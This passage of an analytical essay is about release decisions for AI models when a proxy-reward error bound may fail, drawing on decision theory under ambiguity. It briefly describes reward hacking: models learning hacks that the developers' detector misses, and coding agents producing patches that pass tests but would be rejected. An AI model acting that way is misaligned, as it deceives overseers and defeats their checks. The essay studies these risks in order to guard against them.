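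A fall in reported cases would also be hard to interpret. METR warns that if developers penalise the hacks they detect, models may learn to hack in ways the detector misses. Reports could then fall because a smaller share of hacks was detected, even if the true rate stayed the same.

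## Deciding when the bound itself may be wrong

A developer who accepts that her error bound could fail may still have to decide whether to train and release a model. To decide, she needs to know the probability that the bound will fail. She cannot get this probability from the calculation behind the bound, because that calculation treats the bound's assumptions as true.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

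Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examine the same difficulty in scientific reports about catastrophes. If a report puts the risk at one in a billion, that is the risk provided that the report's argument is sound. Write X for the failure and A for a sound argument. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a developer's analysis puts the chance of a serious failure at one in a million. There is one chance in 1,000 that the analysis is flawed, and if it is, the chance of failure is one in 100. The total is

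0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011,

or about 11 in a million. Ten of the 11 come from the possibility of a flaw, so a more favourable result from the same analysis could bring the total down only to about 10.

This correction matters most when the stated probability is very low. If the stated risk were 10 per cent, the same doubts would hardly change it. Ord and colleagues accept that a flaw could make the true risk lower than stated, but an estimate close to zero cannot fall much further.

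The correction changes a decision only if the stakes are high enough. If the reward is 10 for success and −1,000,000 for failure, the expected value of going ahead is about 9 at the stated risk and about −1 at the corrected one. If the reward for failure is only −100, the expected value is positive at both risks, so the decision is still to go ahead.

Some stated risks are so small that almost any doubt about the supporting argument outweighs them. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist, in a talk, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the reasoning is wrong and, if it is, a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster. The chance of a disaster that the reasoning wrongly ruled out is then 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times the figure in the talk.

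A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. An influential analysis for an earlier collider, RHIC, relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth or the stars. After the collider had run for five years, two researchers pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody survives to observe the cases in which it is destroyed. Their corrected limit on the risk was still below one in a trillion per year.

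In other cases the conclusion is also wrong. In 1954, American designers predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. They understood the underlying theory, and the stakes were high, but their range covered only the reactions they had included.

### A release decision

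Suppose the developer can optimise the proxy fully and release the model, stop training early and release it, or not release it. The payoffs for these options are invented and already reflect how much she dislikes losses.

| Choice | Bound holds | Bound fails |
|---|---|---|
| Full optimisation | 10 | −100 |
| Early stopping | 6 | −20 |
| No release | 0 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the bound fails, the expected values are 10 − 110p for full optimisation, 6 − 26p for early stopping and 0 for no release. Full optimisation is best if p is below 4/84, or about 4.8 per cent. Early stopping is best from there up to 6/26, or about 23 per cent, and above that not releasing the model is best.

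A uniform bound on the regret gives no value for p. A bound with a confidence level gives part of it, namely the chance of failure from sampling error if the model of the errors is right. Suppose that part is 1 per cent, which on its own favours full optimisation. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that the error model is wrong, and the bound fails half the time when it is, then

p = 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%,

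and she should stop early. Collecting more data of the same kind would reduce only the 1 per cent. Even if that fell to zero, p would still be 5 per cent.

### Choosing without a known probability

One response is to estimate p as well as possible and maximise expected value. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on public decisions about AI risk, defends the use of rough probabilities. The engineers who warned about the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials either. When a choice is unavoidable, doing nothing is one of the options, and someone has to compare it with the others using whatever evidence exists. The main objection is that a single number can hide how little evidence supports it. The developer would optimise fully if she put p at 4 per cent and stop early if she put it at 6 per cent, and she may have no reason to prefer one estimate to the other.

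Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, start from this objection. They describe two urns of 100 balls, each ball red or black. One urn holds 50 of each colour, and the mix in the other is unknown. People typically prefer to bet on the known urn whichever colour wins. No single probability explains this, because if black has less than an even chance in the unknown urn, red must have more. Gilboa and Schmeidler propose that people in this position consider a set of probabilities and value each option by its lowest expected utility over the set. They derive this rule from a few axioms, including that mixing two equally good options never makes a person worse off, since the mixture can act as a hedge.

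Releasing the model becomes less attractive as p rises, whether the developer optimises fully or stops early, so only the highest p in the set matters. If she allows every value from 0 to 1, the worst cases are −100 for full optimisation, −20 for early stopping and 0 for not releasing, so she never releases the model. She would also reject any other product that might do harm, however useful it was. If she considers only values from 2 to 10 per cent, the worst case is −1 for full optimisation and 3.4 for early stopping, so she stops early.

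The rule therefore moves the difficulty to choosing the set, which the axioms leave open. Sometimes the exact set does not matter. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* separates choices that are at least as good under every probability in the set from choices that depend on the worst case. Early stopping is best for every p between 6 and 20 per cent, so if the developer is confident only that p lies in that range, she needs neither a precise estimate nor a special rule.

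*Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) builds the set around one trusted model. As in robust planning, an imagined opponent changes the model's probabilities to hurt the decision-maker. One version sets a fixed limit on the KL divergence from the trusted model, and another applies a penalty proportional to that divergence. The penalised version suits someone who has one good model and cannot list the ways it might be wrong.

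Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues give a formula for the penalised value that avoids searching over the opponent's moves. For an option worth g if the bound holds and b if it fails, it is

−λ × log[(1 − q) × e^(−g/λ) + q × e^(−b/λ)],

where q is the chance of failure in the trusted model and λ is the weight of the penalty (a smaller λ again means more caution). With q = 1 per cent and λ = 50, full optimisation is worth 6.1 and early stopping 5.7. The imagined opponent raises the chance of failure to 8.4 per cent for full optimisation but only to 1.7 per cent for early stopping, where a failure does less damage. The developer now switches to early stopping once q exceeds about 1.1 per cent, compared with 4.8 per cent under expected value.

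She still has to choose λ. *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, by Anderson, Hansen and Sargent, uses statistical detection theory to decide how much error to fear, given the data so far. Suppose 20 similar bounds have all held. If bounds failed 10 per cent of the time, all 20 would still hold 12 per cent of the time, so she should take that failure rate seriously. If they failed half the time, all 20 would hold only about once in a million times, so she can disregard that rate.

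*Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) objects that analyses of this kind often begin with strong assumptions and relax them only modestly. The penalised rule has an extreme form of this weakness because, as with a KL limit on a policy, the imagined opponent can never use an event that the trusted model rules out. If the developer has proved within her model that the bound cannot fail, q is 0, and full optimisation is worth 10 however small she makes λ.

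For someone who fears that all her models are wrong, Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues propose valuing each option at the lowest of these penalised values across her models. The other models she considers, which have no scientific justification of their own, serve as a "protective belt" around the ones she has reasons for. The axioms behind the rule also make a guaranteed outcome the default, so she chooses an uncertain option over it only if the option is at least as good under every one of her models, after allowing for error in each. Suppose the chance of failure is 1 per cent under one of her models and 3 per cent under the other, with λ = 50. Full optimisation is then worth −0.8, less than not releasing, while early stopping is worth 5.0.

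The table compares the rules.

| Rule and inputs | Full optimisation | Early stopping | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, p = 1% | 8.9 | 5.7 | Full optimisation |
| Worst case, p = 1% or 3% | 6.7 | 5.2 | Full optimisation |
| Penalised departure from 1%, λ = 50 | 6.1 | 5.7 | Full optimisation |
| Penalised departure from 1% or 3%, λ = 50 | −0.8 | 5.0 | Early stopping |
| Worst case, any p | −100 | −20 | No release |

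Even under the broader rule, the KL penalty keeps the failure out of the calculation if every one of her models gives it zero probability. If she makes the allowance for error too wide, she may find that she can say little of use about the decision, as Hansen and Marinacci (2016) observe in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*.

In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, Lanzani (2025) lets the allowance depend on experience. His decision-maker chooses repeatedly, and worries more about misspecification the worse her models fit the results. She measures this with a likelihood ratio, which compares her best model's fit with that of less restricted alternatives. In the long run, this approach secures at least the safe payoff if all her models are wrong, and leaves no regret if one of them is right. Neither ordinary expected utility nor the original penalised rule achieves both.

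The method can produce cycles. In one application, a central bank follows a cautious policy whose results its models predict well. Its concern about the models fades and it adopts a more aggressive policy, but then the predictions fail and it returns to caution. A developer could follow the same path by training lightly, finding that her bound holds, and then training harder. The bound would have held at first because light training is less likely to expose the errors it omits. She can learn from such a cycle unless a failure does permanent damage.

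### Estimating how often bounds fail

All these rules need a number from outside the bound, whether a probability, the top of a range or the weight of a penalty. Past failures are the most direct evidence for this number. For scientific arguments in general, Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which estimates that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat such rates as a lower limit on serious flaws, because many flaws never lead to a retraction. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and copying. These figures don't measure how often bounds on a reward fail, but they make an error rate of one in a million implausible for a long argument.

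The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain an error. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the RHIC analysis, so if each step has a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, there is a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one mistake overall. They suggest considering separately whether the theory is adequate, whether the model fits the case, and whether the calculations are correct. For a reward bound, the theory might be that people's wishes fit a single reward function, and the model might be a list of features with a noise distribution. The calculations would include the training code, but checking that code cannot reveal a feature missing from the model.

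A developer could also count how often her own earlier bounds held. If she starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, 20 successes and no failures give an average estimate of 1/22, or 4.5 per cent, which is just low enough to justify full optimisation on expected value. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below the 4.8 per cent threshold for full optimisation, she needs 62 successes without a failure, or 12 for the 23 per cent threshold for early stopping. These figures apply only if the earlier cases resemble the new one. Bounds for weaker models or shorter training runs may have held because nothing tested them hard.

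An adversarial search tests the current bound. Ord and colleagues recommend that one team try to assess the risk objectively while another tries to show that the danger is real, with the two teams repeatedly criticizing each other's work. For a coding agent, the second team could look for patches that pass the tests but reviewers would reject. A single such patch disproves a uniform bound if its error exceeds the bound.

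The meaning of an unsuccessful search depends on how good the searchers are. Suppose p is 10 per cent beforehand, and the team would find an existing fault 70 per cent of the time. If it finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives

(0.1 × 0.3)/(0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) ≈ 3.2%,

which is low enough for full optimisation. If the team would find only 30 per cent of faults, p falls only to 7.2 per cent, and the developer should still stop early. The break-even detection rate is 55 per cent. She can estimate the team's rate by planting faults and counting how many it finds, but she can plant only faults she has thought of, and the team may be worse at finding others.

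Independent arguments help because one may hold when another fails. Ord and colleagues praise a later analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider for combining such arguments. Its first argument is that any black holes the collider produced would quickly decay. If they did not, they would probably keep their electric charge. Only black holes that lost their charge quickly could be dangerous when a collider produces them but harmless when cosmic rays do. If this argument also failed, either the black holes would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or similar black holes from cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers still observe.

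The benefit shrinks if the arguments share a weakness. Two independent arguments that are each wrong 10 per cent of the time are both wrong 1 per cent of the time. If 3 percentage points of each argument's error come from a common cause, such as the same graders, both are wrong about 3.5 per cent of the time.

The developer can also test smaller predictions of her error model, as Ord and colleagues advise for rare disasters. Suppose a band should contain 95 per cent of reviewers' grades, and she grades 100 outputs from a partly trained policy. If 12 grades fall outside the band, she has good reason to distrust it, because a correct band would miss 12 or more only about 0.4 per cent of the time. A good result is weaker evidence that the band is correct, since it may fail later in training, or only in rare cases that cause most of the loss.

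### When to ask people

Instead of refining p, the developer could pay people to examine the finished model before she releases it. Suppose a review would reveal for certain whether the bound has failed. She would then release the fully optimised model if the bound held and withhold it otherwise, for an expected value of 10 × (1 − p). Compared with her best choice without a review, she gains

- 100p if p is below 4.8 per cent;
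- 4 + 16p if p is between 4.8 and 23 per cent;
- 10 × (1 − p) if p is above 23 per cent.

The gain is largest, about 7.7, where she is undecided between early stopping and no release. If the review costs 1, it is worthwhile whenever p is between 1 and 90 per cent, so she needs only a very rough idea of p to decide to ask.

A review is worth less when reviewers can miss failures. Suppose p is 10 per cent and reviewers detect a failed bound 80 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The review is then worth 3.6, compared with 5.6 for a perfect one. If they detect only 30 per cent of failures, she should still stop early after a clean review, and the review is worth 0.6, less than it costs. Reviewers who share the proxy's error add nothing, no matter how many she hires. A review is also most useful before release, while she can still withhold the model.

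### Bounds on bounds

Any estimate of p rests on a further argument, which may also be flawed. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that no argument can fully account for the possibility that it is wrong, including their own. In their example, doubt about a report raises the estimate from the report's one in a billion to about one in a million. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that their reasoning is wrong and the report's figure is right, the combined estimate is about one in 10 million, still 100 times the report's.

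They also answer the worry that such doubts would forbid everything. The developer has a specific reason to expect more failures from full optimisation than from no release, because strong optimisation favours behaviour that the proxy overrates. There is no comparable reason to avoid dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it will not destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out.

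She can stop adding levels of doubt when another level would not change her choice. Suppose she estimates p at 8 per cent, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the estimate is worthless, in which case she would use 50 per cent. The combined estimate is 12.2 per cent, and early stopping is still best. If she also gives the 50 per cent figure a 10 per cent chance of being worthless, the total can move by at most half a percentage point, too little to change her choice. If her initial estimate had been 3 per cent, the first level of doubt would have raised it to 7.7 per cent and changed her choice from full optimisation to early stopping. Choosing full optimisation therefore requires a more reliable estimate than choosing early stopping does.

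This reply assumes that each new doubt carries less weight than the last. If the same blind spot affects the bound, the estimate of the bound's reliability, and the check on that estimate, all three may fail together, and the later doubts do not become negligible.

She can also make the choice depend less on p by limiting the damage from a failure. If she could withdraw a faulty model quickly enough to reduce the loss under full optimisation from 100 to 40, full optimisation would be best up to a p of about 17 per cent instead of 4.8 per cent. But the system that triggers the withdrawal has to work when the bound has failed, and it may miss the failure if it relies on the same proxy.
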